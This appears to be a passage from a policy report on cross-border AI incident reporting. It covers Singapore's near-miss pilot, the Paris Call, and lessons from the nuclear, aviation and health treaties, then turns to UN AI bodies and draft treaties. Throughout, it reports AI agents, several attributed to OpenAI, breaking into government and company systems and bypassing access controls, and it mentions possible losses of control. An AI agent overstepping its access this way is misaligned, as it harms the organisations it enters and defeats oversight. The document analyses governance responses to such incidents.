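Wong justified the pilot by saying that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses everywhere use the models and see them fail. He therefore wants users to share serious failures and near misses. He noted that many of these would fall outside existing reporting requirements, but that other users could still learn from them. He took the idea from aviation, where near misses are reported and studied.

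A report under the EU and American state laws normally starts with the developer and goes to a regulator, but under Singapore's design it would start with the user, so deploying states would supply information as well as receive it. No host government would have to approve the exchange. The participants would also collect evidence that developers often lack. A record of failures from a dozen countries would be valuable to OpenAI or the US government, and the participants could ask for earlier warnings in return.

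The pilot could also combine reports from different users and developers, which Schwab and colleagues found no public body does in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. But users can report only what they notice, and Services Australia had not noticed the agent in its portal, so the pilot would not have revealed that intrusion any sooner.

### A near miss in a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi uses a frontier model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters in Swahili. Shortly after the developer updates the model, a pharmacist spots a letter that lists methotrexate as a daily dose instead of a weekly one, a mistake that can be fatal. She corrects it before the patient goes home. Staff then check the last 1,000 letters and find three such errors, including the first, all of which someone had caught in time.

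Nobody has come to harm, so neither the EU's law nor California's would require a report, and Kenya has no AI law that would. Under the pilot the hospital could send one to a contact point in the Kenyan health ministry. Wong has not published a form, but a useful one might look like this:

| Field | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Dangerous error in a model's output, caught before harm |
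| Model | Name of the product and date of the last update |
| Task | Discharge letters, from English notes into Swahili |
| What went wrong | A weekly dose became a daily one |
| How often | 3 times in 1,000 letters |
| Who caught it | Pharmacists |
| What the hospital changed | A pharmacist now reads every letter that mentions a weekly medicine |

The hospital leaves out patients' names and doctors' notes, and the ministry removes the hospital's name before sending the report to the other participants.

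At this stage the three errors could be bad luck. If the model made one such error per 1,000 letters before the update, a hospital would find three or more in 1,000 about 8 per cent of the time by chance. The ministry therefore asks hospitals in four other participating countries to check 1,000 letters each. Together they find 12 errors, compared with the four expected at the old rate. At that rate, 12 or more would occur by chance only about once in 1,100 times, so the update is now the main suspected cause.

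The calculation depends on the form recording how many letters the hospital checked as well as how many errors it found, and on the ministry approaching hospitals that had not complained. If the ministry had pooled only the reports hospitals volunteered, it would have overestimated the error rate, because hospitals with no errors rarely write to say so.

All five countries can now tell their hospitals to check weekly medicines, and the hospitals can do this without knowing how the model works. The countries can also take the evidence to the developer, which has the logs and can reverse the update. A company might ignore one hospital in Nairobi, but would find it harder to ignore five health ministries with the same complaint.

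A report from another kind of ministry could be harder to share. If an AI agent at a tax authority got past the authority's access controls, an accurate description of how it did so would also help an attacker. Until its engineers fixed the flaw, the authority would do well to report only which product was involved and what kind of control the agent got past.

The hospital must also be willing to report. It may fear lawsuits, and its contract with the software supplier may forbid it to discuss faults. Wong said the exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. That is reasonable, but few reports will arrive if suppliers can call any fault commercially sensitive. Governments that buy the software could insist on the right to report its faults. The pilot would also need a severity threshold, because a small office could not review every minor error, such as a wrong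 date in a letter. Participants could begin with errors that might have killed or seriously injured someone.

### The Paris call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France obtained ten company signatures for the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), at a meeting that about 50 people attended in Paris or by video. No company had signed Norway and Finland's statement or Singapore's proposal. The Paris Call cites the September statement as part of the groundwork.

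Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the signatories announced by the Canadian prime minister's office. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil society organisations are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

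Published counts of the signatories differ, probably because not everyone at the meeting signed. Global News includes Japan among the endorsers, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone all took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). All six signatory governments had also backed the September statement, but most of that statement's supporters, including Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, were not among the first to sign in Paris.

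ABC Color reports that the signatories promised to strengthen early warning and notification of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control, and to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on such incidents. Under the same commitments, developers will inform the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

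Because the signatories agreed only to study a mechanism, they have not yet decided who would receive a warning. If an OpenAI agent entered a Norwegian hospital's network tomorrow, Norway could remind the company of its promise but could not cite an agreed contact or deadline. OpenAI might also need the US government's goodwill to keep that promise. The White House, which reportedly asked the company to keep new models from the British institute, could also ask it to withhold a warning.

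States that did not sign may gain most from the plan to publish test results. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a common format in a public repository, so a ministry in Peru could compare two models before buying either. The repository would not replace incident notifications.

Governments also plan to open secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could bring in information that companies would prefer not to report. But an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco who used a French channel would be taking a risk, because the whistleblower protections in California's AI law do not cover reports to foreign governments.

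The missing signatures limit what the call can achieve. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. No Chinese company signed either. The Straits Times names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as companies that have said their models broke into other organisations. Google and Meta must still report serious incidents to the EU if their most capable models are on its market, but a Canadian or Norwegian victim can expect no notice from them under the call.

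### Whether voluntary reporting is enough

Critics object that none of this is binding. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc, who adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's announcement had no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that such promises have failed before and will fail again without regulators to follow up.

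Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, criticised the September statement on other grounds. He said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could restrain developers now by enforcing Europe's existing rules and the laws against hacking, according to cash.ch. He believed that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. Tougher enforcement may well prevent some incidents. It would do less to inform a government that needs to know about an incident, because a company whose executives face prison has more reason not to report it.

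How much the lack of force matters depends on who does the reporting. A developer whose agent has broken into a ministry has much to lose by admitting it, so a promise to report, with no penalty for breaking it, gives the ministry little protection. A hospital that caught an error before it did harm has less to hide, and near-miss schemes in other industries are mostly voluntary. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to the Paris call, which relies on companies to report their own serious incidents, than to Singapore's pilot.

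Wong answers that a pilot lets countries find the practical difficulties and build confidence before they consider anything larger. This is fair, since existing laws define a reportable incident in different ways. A form that five health ministries have used for a year would be a better basis for a law than one that lawyers drafted without seeing any reports. Officials who have exchanged ten routine reports without a leak will also be more willing to send an embarrassing one.

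Governments may treat the pilot as a reason to delay legislation. They could reduce this risk by setting an end date and then publishing how many reports they exchanged, how long each took to arrive, and how many led a recipient to change something. If hardly any reports led to changes, the critics would have been right about the pilot too.

EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that they mostly wanted to speed up AI adoption, though Estonia and Finland also argued for a new EU measure on the risks. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called after the Paris meeting for more exchange between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states may supervise models in different ways. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of Britain's AI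 Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions when Britain chairs the group in 2027. As G20 members, the United States and China would have to respond to any proposal for shared reporting there, but either could block it because the group works by consensus.

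## How nuclear, aviation and health treaties divide the duty to inform

Long before frontier models existed, governments accepted binding duties to warn each other about nuclear accidents, air crashes and epidemics. Several AI proposals borrow from these duties. Singapore's prime minister took the idea for his pilot scheme from aviation, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) uses nuclear power and aviation software as models for liability and safety records. Each treaty puts the duty to inform on a different state and offers that state something different in return, which helps explain why some governments report promptly and others keep quiet.

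### Nuclear accidents: the state with the reactor warns the others

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On 28 April a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Managers there at first suspected a leak at their own plant. The Soviet government published a statement of a few sentences that evening, after Swedish officials began asking questions. Because of the delay of about two days, neighbouring countries missed the period when iodine tablets and warnings about fresh milk protect people best.

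Five months later, states adopted a treaty meant to prevent a repeat. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must give notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. A government therefore cannot wait for proof of harm. It must "forthwith" tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and every state that the accident may physically affect what has happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. The IAEA passes the notice to its members, all parties to the treaty and any other state at risk, so a country can receive a warning without having signed the treaty.

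More detail must follow promptly. Most of what the convention asks for has a plain counterpart in an AI incident:

| What a nuclear notice covers | What an AI notice could cover |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the agent acted and which system it entered |
| Facility or activity involved | Model and developer |
| Assumed cause and likely development | Suspected cause, and whether the agent is still running |
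| Kind and quantity of material released | What the agent copied, changed or left behind |
| Weather and radiation measurements | Signs by which other victims can recognise the agent |
| Protective measures taken or planned | What the developer has shut down and what the victim should do |

The reporting state sends the facts it has and adds to them later. Each party must also name a contact point that is always available, and the IAEA keeps a list of these contacts. With a similar list, a warning about the Medicare portal could have gone to an official on duty instead of an inbox for public tips.

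The convention has no general exemption for the military. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on a plain reading includes the reactor in a naval submarine. Nuclear weapons are not on its list of facilities and activities, so a state need not report fallout from a test or an accident with a warhead. It may do so voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said that they would. An AI treaty could similarly leave out models built into weapons but cover a defence ministry's experimental agent that accidentally enters a foreign hospital's computer systems. Governments would probably resist even this, because an intrusion by a military agent may be espionage that they do not intend to admit.

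A state that reports gets little in return beyond the same promise from others, though it can also ask for help under a companion treaty adopted on the same day. The exchange of promises is valuable to a country like France, which has reactors and neighbours with reactors, and even more valuable to states that have nothing to report. Denmark and Norway had no nuclear power stations, yet the United Nations Treaty Series (1986) lists them with Czechoslovakia as the three states whose signatures brought the convention into force.

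This reciprocity is much weaker in AI. The United States and China can warn each other about their frontier models, but Kenya has no such models to warn them about. It would have to offer something else in return, such as reports of how foreign models fail in Kenya.

Serious accidents have been too rare to show how well states comply. The best-known apparent failure was in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. No government has reported an accident, and Russia denies that one took place there. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could argue that even a confirmed leak would not have triggered the duty to inform. The convention sets no numerical threshold, so the government with the most reason to conceal an accident is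 the first to judge whether it must be reported.

One little-known treaty article lets a country without nuclear activities ask the IAEA to study the feasibility of a radiation monitoring system if it borders a nuclear state outside the treaty. An AI version might help a ministry set up logging to detect AI agents on its own networks. It would be useful even if the states that host frontier developers never joined the agreement.

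### Air accidents: the state where the aircraft crashes leads

Aviation gives the leading role to the country where an accident happens, even if nobody there built, owned or flew the aircraft. The rules are in ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), from the UN's civil aviation agency. They distinguish the state where the accident occurs from four others with a connection to the aircraft, and give a smaller set of rights to states whose citizens die or suffer serious injuries. No AI law makes these distinctions, but most of them carry over:

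| State in aviation | Its connection to the accident | Closest AI counterpart | In the Medicare intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The accident happened on its territory | The affected state | Australia |
| Registry | The aircraft is on its register | A state that licenses or registers the model | None |
| Operator | The airline has its main place of business there | The home of whoever runs the agent | United States |
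| Design | It has authority over the aircraft's designer | The home of the developer | United States |
| Manufacture | It has authority over the firm that assembled the aircraft | The home of the firm that built the agent around the model | United States |
| Casualties | It lost citizens, or had citizens seriously injured | A state whose people suffered serious harm | None known |

OpenAI designed, built and ran the Medicare agent, so the United States holds three of the roles. In other cases, different states would often hold these roles. If a hospital in Nairobi used Canadian software built on an American model, Kenya would be the state of occurrence and the state of the operator, Canada the state of manufacture and the United States the state of design.

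The state of occurrence normally sends the first notice. It must tell the other four "with a minimum of delay", and must also tell ICAO if the aircraft is a jet or weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. Australia needed the reverse in June, when only the developer could have known. But if the state of occurrence is unaware of a serious incident, Annex 13 requires the state of registry or of the operator to inform it. Under an equivalent AI rule, the US government would have had to tell Australia about the portal as soon as it knew. Annex 13 also forbids delaying a notice because some facts are missing.

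The state where an aircraft accident occurs must investigate it, though it can delegate the work. The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. The states of design and manufacture can also bring advisers whom the companies propose. A state whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights, who may visit the scene, follow the investigation's progress and see facts that the investigators have cleared for release.

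Under these rules, Australian investigators would have led the Medicare investigation, joined by an American official with OpenAI engineers as advisers. Neither the official nor the engineers could have disclosed findings without Australia's consent, although the official could have reported home so that the United States could act on a safety problem. The United States would have had 30 days to comment on the draft report, or 60 on request, and Australia would have had to append any comments it rejected if the United States asked. Australia would have had to publish the final report within a year if possible. It has not published the full text of its own rapid review.

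The same duty covers near misses. Annex 13 defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and notes that the two differ "only in the result". States must investigate serious incidents involving aircraft over 2,250 kilograms. Basing the duty on how close an event came to disaster is workable for AI if investigators can see what the agent was about to do.

Every participant in an air accident investigation benefits. Investigators get expertise that few countries have. The state of design learns quickly about a fault that may exist in every aircraft of the same type, and can correct mistakes in the report. Companies and crews get a process meant only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators must keep witness statements and cockpit recordings for safety work unless a designated authority decides that the reasons for disclosure outweigh the likely damage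 to future investigations. Police and courts can still hold separate proceedings. Australia could adopt that separation alongside its planned criminal penalties, so that engineers could explain a failure to safety investigators without giving prosecutors evidence against themselves or their company.

States usually cooperate after large accidents, but airlines have complained for years that many final reports never appear. Cooperation failed badly after Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. For three days Iran denied shooting it down. As the state of occurrence, Iran then led the investigation into its own armed forces. Annex 13 requires investigators to arrange for the reading of flight recorders "without delay", but the recorders were not read until July. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, had only the narrower rights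 of a state with casualties.

Under a recommendation in the current edition of Annex 13, if the state of occurrence neither investigates nor delegates, the state of registry can ask to take over, followed in order by the states of the operator, design and manufacture. A state that receives no answer within 30 days should proceed with the information it has, but the recommendation gives it no right to the wreckage. States may also depart from most of Annex 13 if they notify ICAO, though the underlying convention still obliges them to hold an inquiry into certain accidents, admit observers from the state of registry and send that state the findings.

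For AI, the most important difference is who holds the record of what happened. After a crash, the state where the aircraft came down usually has the flight recorder, but an AI agent's fullest record stays on the developer's servers. Giving Australia the lead would therefore have meant little unless the United States had to obtain OpenAI's logs and hand them over. Annex 13 offers a model for this duty. When an aircraft has an accident over one country and lands in another, the state of registry or of the operator must supply the recorder data on request.

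### Health emergencies: 24 hours to report, and losses for those who do

The International Health Regulations put the duty to inform on the state where an outbreak happens. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current text, which took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. A government must tell WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. Officials assess whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The government must notify WHO if at least two of these are true, and must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. Officials can apply this test before they know the cause or the final number of victims, which makes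 it more useful for early warning than most AI laws' thresholds.

The deadline runs from the assessment, so a slow assessment can delay the warning without breaking the rule. WHO can use other sources, including the press, to depend less on the reporting government. It can ask a government to confirm a report, and the government has 24 hours to reply with whatever it knows. If the government then declines WHO's offer to help assess the event and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it has with other states. No international body could have done this when independent researchers linked OpenAI's agents to RubyGems. The European Commission could question the company, but a government outside the EU had to rely on news reports.

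WHO normally keeps a government's notice from general circulation until WHO declares an emergency, international spread is confirmed or another listed condition is met. This protects a state that reports an outbreak and then contains it. The state can also ask for technical advice and expert teams. Under the amended text, WHO must work to remove barriers to medicines and vaccines during an emergency.

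The Regulations do not compensate a state for lost trade and tourism. They aim to avoid "unnecessary interference" with both, but WHO's recommendations to other governments are not binding. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which became public on 15 May 2026, tested this protection. According to Ars Technica's *Ebola outbreak* (2026), by 17 May the country had 10 confirmed cases, 336 suspected cases and 88 deaths, and Uganda had two confirmed cases. WHO declared an emergency that day. DW reported that WHO also urged governments not to close borders or restrict travel and trade out of fear, because people and goods might then cross without checks.

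Within days, the United States barred travellers from the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan based on nationality. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days and linked the decision to the football World Cup. Uganda faced these measures after reporting two confirmed cases. Völkerrechtsblog's *Ebola and International Health Regulations* describes the measures as symptoms of a structural tension in the rules. At the end of May, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked governments to reconsider such bans because they undermine transparency and trust, according to News On AIR's *WHO chief calls for reconsideration of travel bans* (2026). Similarly, after South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries stopped flights from the region within days.

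In these cases, the states that received the warning were at fault. Some travel restrictions may be justified, and a government protecting its own people will not always wait for WHO's advice, but a ban that does little for health still punishes the country that reported. A health ministry elsewhere that finds an unusual cluster of deaths can see that reporting is likely to harm its own country, and may ask for one more laboratory test before it calls WHO.

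The American export order of June, which followed a warning about Anthropic's safeguards, is a similar case in AI. A researcher who finds the next flaw might reasonably hesitate to report it. A developer that reports honestly also risks having governments ban its model while a less candid competitor's model stays on sale.

The International Health Regulations require a state to explain its reasons to WHO if its measures go beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupt international traffic. An AI agreement could likewise require a government to explain why it suspended a model after receiving a notice, and could set a date for reviewing the suspension. This would not prevent every overreaction, but governments would find it harder to keep a suspension in place after the developer had fixed the fault.

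### The Pandemic Agreement: samples in exchange for vaccines

Poorer countries also object that they may share samples of a dangerous virus and then be unable to buy the vaccine that companies develop from them. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 partly to address this. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they make them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices under binding contracts, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*. WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that a fixed share from each manufacturer was one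 of developing countries' main demands.

The exchange does not yet exist. Its details will be set out in an annex, and the agreement will open for signature only once members have adopted that annex (WHO, 2025). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications (MyJoyOnline). Negotiators were due to finish in May 2026 but missed the deadline. Their ninth meeting ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). They will meet three more times between January and March and hope to finish by May 2027. Compliance cannot be measured because nothing is in force, and the missed deadline is the clearest failure so far.

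A central dispute is whether users of the genetic data must identify themselves. Developed countries want anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymity would let researchers start work without delay, but WHO could not tell which company had used a sequence and owed vaccines in return. Members also disagree about which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

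Deploying states could try a similar exchange with AI developers, trading their records of failures for early warnings. Given the dispute over anonymity, ministries could start by sharing incident reports only with developers that sign a contract to warn contributors within a fixed number of days. If the reports were in an open database, any developer could use them without owing anything in return. Officials would need to exempt urgent safety reports from this condition, because withholding one to gain leverage would endanger the people the exchange is meant to protect.

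The ministries would be in a weaker position than a country with a new virus. That country may at first be the only one with a sample, while a developer can find many failures in its own logs. The developer may also value the ministries' records less than a vaccine company values a virus, because it can sell the model without them.

The negotiations also show the danger of making a duty to warn depend on a deal about benefits. States must still report outbreaks within 24 hours while the vaccine talks continue, because that duty is in a separate instrument. An AI agreement that tied incident notices to a share of computing power or guaranteed access could leave everyone without notices for years.

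### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In all three fields, governments have the duty to warn other countries and have ways to find out what happened. They license and inspect reactors, for example, and their health ministries receive reports from hospitals. The nuclear convention covers private operators, but a government has to send only the data available to it. Unless host states also passed domestic reporting laws, an AI treaty with the same wording would have the same weakness as the US-China channel, through which governments can share only what they know. The amended health rules similarly require states to adjust their laws or administration where necessary so that their national contact points can do their work.

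Kierans and colleagues raise a related problem, that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators being able to see them. They propose, in part, linking certification to a cap on liability, as American law does for nuclear operators. A cap would give developers a reason to open their records, but victims would bear any losses above it, and some of those victims might be in countries that had no say in setting it. If the United States used a cap to encourage reporting, foreign victims should at least receive the reports.

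Harm from AI can also stay hidden, unlike a radioactive cloud or a crashed airliner. The Soviet Union could not keep Chernobyl secret because Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government that reports an accident loses 30 units of trade and receives help worth 10. If it stays silent and others find out, it loses the same 30 units and another 15 through lost trust. The net loss from reporting is 20 units, and the expected loss from silence is 45 units times the chance of discovery, so reporting is the better choice only if that chance is above about 44 per cent. The chance would be well above that for a large nuclear release, but it might not be for an AI agent that copies files and leaves.

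If the chance of discovery were only 20 per cent, a state would lose 9 units by staying silent. Other governments could still make honesty the better choice by keeping a reporting state's trade losses below 19 units. Restraint by the states that receive a warning can thus partly make up for the difficulty of detecting AI incidents, which is a further reason to limit bans in the agreement that creates the duty.

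The location of an AI incident may also be hard to identify. Annex 13 assumes an accident site, and the nuclear convention assumes that wind and distance determine who is at risk. A jailbreak works wherever people can use the model, so every state "may be affected" as soon as someone publishes it. For these cases, having a central body alert everyone, as the IAEA and WHO do, makes more sense than requiring each host to choose whom to notify. For an intrusion into an identifiable system, notifying the victim's government directly is faster.

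A notice about an AI system can also help someone cause the next incident. A nuclear accident report about wind and iodine doesn't explain how to build a reactor, and the cause of an air crash is rarely much use to an attacker. Pathogens are a closer parallel, because a genetic sequence that helps one laboratory make a vaccine could help another make a weapon. Health negotiators have still treated sharing as necessary, and are arguing over which laboratories and databases should handle the material. A similar compromise for AI would send the basic facts to every affected state and working exploits only to a few secure institutes.

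## United Nations bodies and draft AI treaties: information for every state

Nuclear and health notices go through the IAEA and WHO, to which nearly every country belongs. AI has no comparable body. The UN has created two forums open to all its members, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can make a developer or a host state disclose anything. Several researchers have drafted treaties that would create stronger powers, but these mainly cover how companies train models.

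### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, sets out the mandate of both bodies. The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It publishes one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and may add thematic briefs. It can consult outside experts informally. The resolution gives it no power to demand documents, inspect a model or collect incident reports, so it depends on what companies, governments and researchers publish or volunteer. Neither body's mandate covers military AI.

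The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The United States and China have two members each, and the other 36 come from elsewhere. This balance affects which questions the Panel studies, but it does not give members more data.

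The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others discuss AI governance, and its co-chairs write a summary. At the second meeting, Australia could describe the Medicare intrusion and ask the American delegation what it knew, but the Americans would not have to answer. After that meeting, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue either body, during a review at the session that opens in September 2027.

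### What the two bodies delivered in 2026

The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) states that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It adds that most UN members rely on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, and that even most advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

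The members also found that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. A developer that tests mainly in English may therefore miss the failures that a ministry in East Africa most needs to know about.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This restraint probably helps the Panel keep the trust of governments that disagree with each other, but it also meant the Panel described the dependence on goodwill without proposing a duty that would reduce it.

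The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers among over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: the promise of AI for development, the gaps in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include incident notices or the exchange of test results. However, according to a UN transcript, one speaker asked for "minimum practical compatibility" in testing and incident reporting, which each country would introduce as its institutions allowed.

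The most practical product was an enlarged online directory of UN help with AI, including training and fellowships. Officials counted 623 capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A Kenyan regulator could use the directory to find training in assessing a technical alert, but would have to get the alert itself from another source.

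### What developing countries, the United States and China want

The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The statement asked for rules that share the benefits of AI and objected to a handful of large economies deciding them alone. It also warned that countries could come to depend on foreign systems that companies had trained on those countries' own data. In April, the G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, asked for help with travel costs so that its members could attend (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026).

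Tanner and colleagues report that, in the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. These priorities overlap, because developing countries need help with evaluations, purchasing standards and incident reporting, according to a session report by eTrade for all. In the same report, the Indian researcher Urvashi Aneja describes the lack of oversight capacity as one of the least-discussed AI divides. But if deploying states ask mainly for computing power and training, host states will feel little pressure to offer notices as well.

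Okolo and Raji argue that Western governments and companies dominate the writing of AI rules and often sideline the priorities of the Global Majority. For example, a reporting threshold as high as California's would leave out a model that repeatedly gets medicine doses wrong in Swahili.

The United States has been the most hostile to UN involvement. It alone pushed back at the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in February 2026 that his country "totally" rejects global governance of AI. The United States still sent an official, Katie Strickland, to Geneva. She argued that governments should treat industry as a full partner because companies often understand AI development better than governments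 do, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. States that only deploy AI could cite this knowledge gap as a reason for companies to tell them more.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) says that China wants the UN to be the "main channel" and that AI should benefit everyone. China is also setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw no clear commitments in the organization and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones.

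### Three draft treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), published by the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, reviews treaty proposals and offers a draft of its own. Under this "conditional" treaty, a company could continue to develop a model only if the risks were acceptable. AI safety institutes would set a threshold of training computation, and they or other public bodies would examine the inner workings of each model above it at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. Ideally the treaty would also cover military models.

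The review also describes a certification scheme by Robert Trager and others (2023) and a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others (2024). A framework convention sets broad obligations and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. The table compares the three proposals as Scholefield and colleagues present them.

| | Conditional treaty | Certification scheme | Framework convention |
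|---|---|---|---|
| Who must provide information | Developers and cloud companies | States, to show that they meet international standards | Left to protocols |
| Who receives it | Safety institutes and a "designated authority" | A new International AI Organisation | Left to protocols |
| Access for states without developers | No stated right to test results | Certification on the same standards, with no stated right to reports | A share in benefits and decisions, with details to follow |
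| What those states give | Oversight of their own cloud companies and chip sales | Limits on AI trade with uncertified states | Consent to common limits on risky development |
| What they gain | Safer models, and possibly shared technology | Safer models and trade with certified states | Safer models and shared benefits |

On this account, none of the three gives an affected state a right to be told about an incident. The conditional treaty comes closest to producing the necessary evidence, because examiners would see a model before its release. They might have noticed that OpenAI's experimental agent tended to bypass access controls. But the draft does not require them to tell other countries, and it leaves incident reporting to separate measures that governments could adopt sooner. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to be required to report harm and citizens to be allowed to report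 it, partly because the reports would build public support for a treaty.

Access would probably be unequal in practice too. Some research suggests that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction. Other institutes would then have to accept the results. For example, an American institute might tell Kenya that a model had passed a test without showing Kenya the test. The same research recommends regional institutes for states that lack their own.

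Several other drafts have thresholds that are out of date. Tolga Bilge's draft would ban any training run above 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the Californian threshold. Every developer that passes Schwab and colleagues' test for a frontier developer has already exceeded that limit. The United States and China would have to stop their companies from training models as large as some those companies already have. Trager's lower threshold of 10^24 operations would probably cover Mistral and Cohere, so France and Canada would have to supervise their own developers, as well as benefiting from supervision abroad.

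### Whether the bargain works

A host state's best reason to sign is that its rival would have to sign too. The United States could lose its lead without removing the danger if it paused a dangerous model and China did not. Scholefield and colleagues therefore consider both countries essential. But in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that either would join. The United States can already regulate its companies at home, so it gains little from binding itself by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

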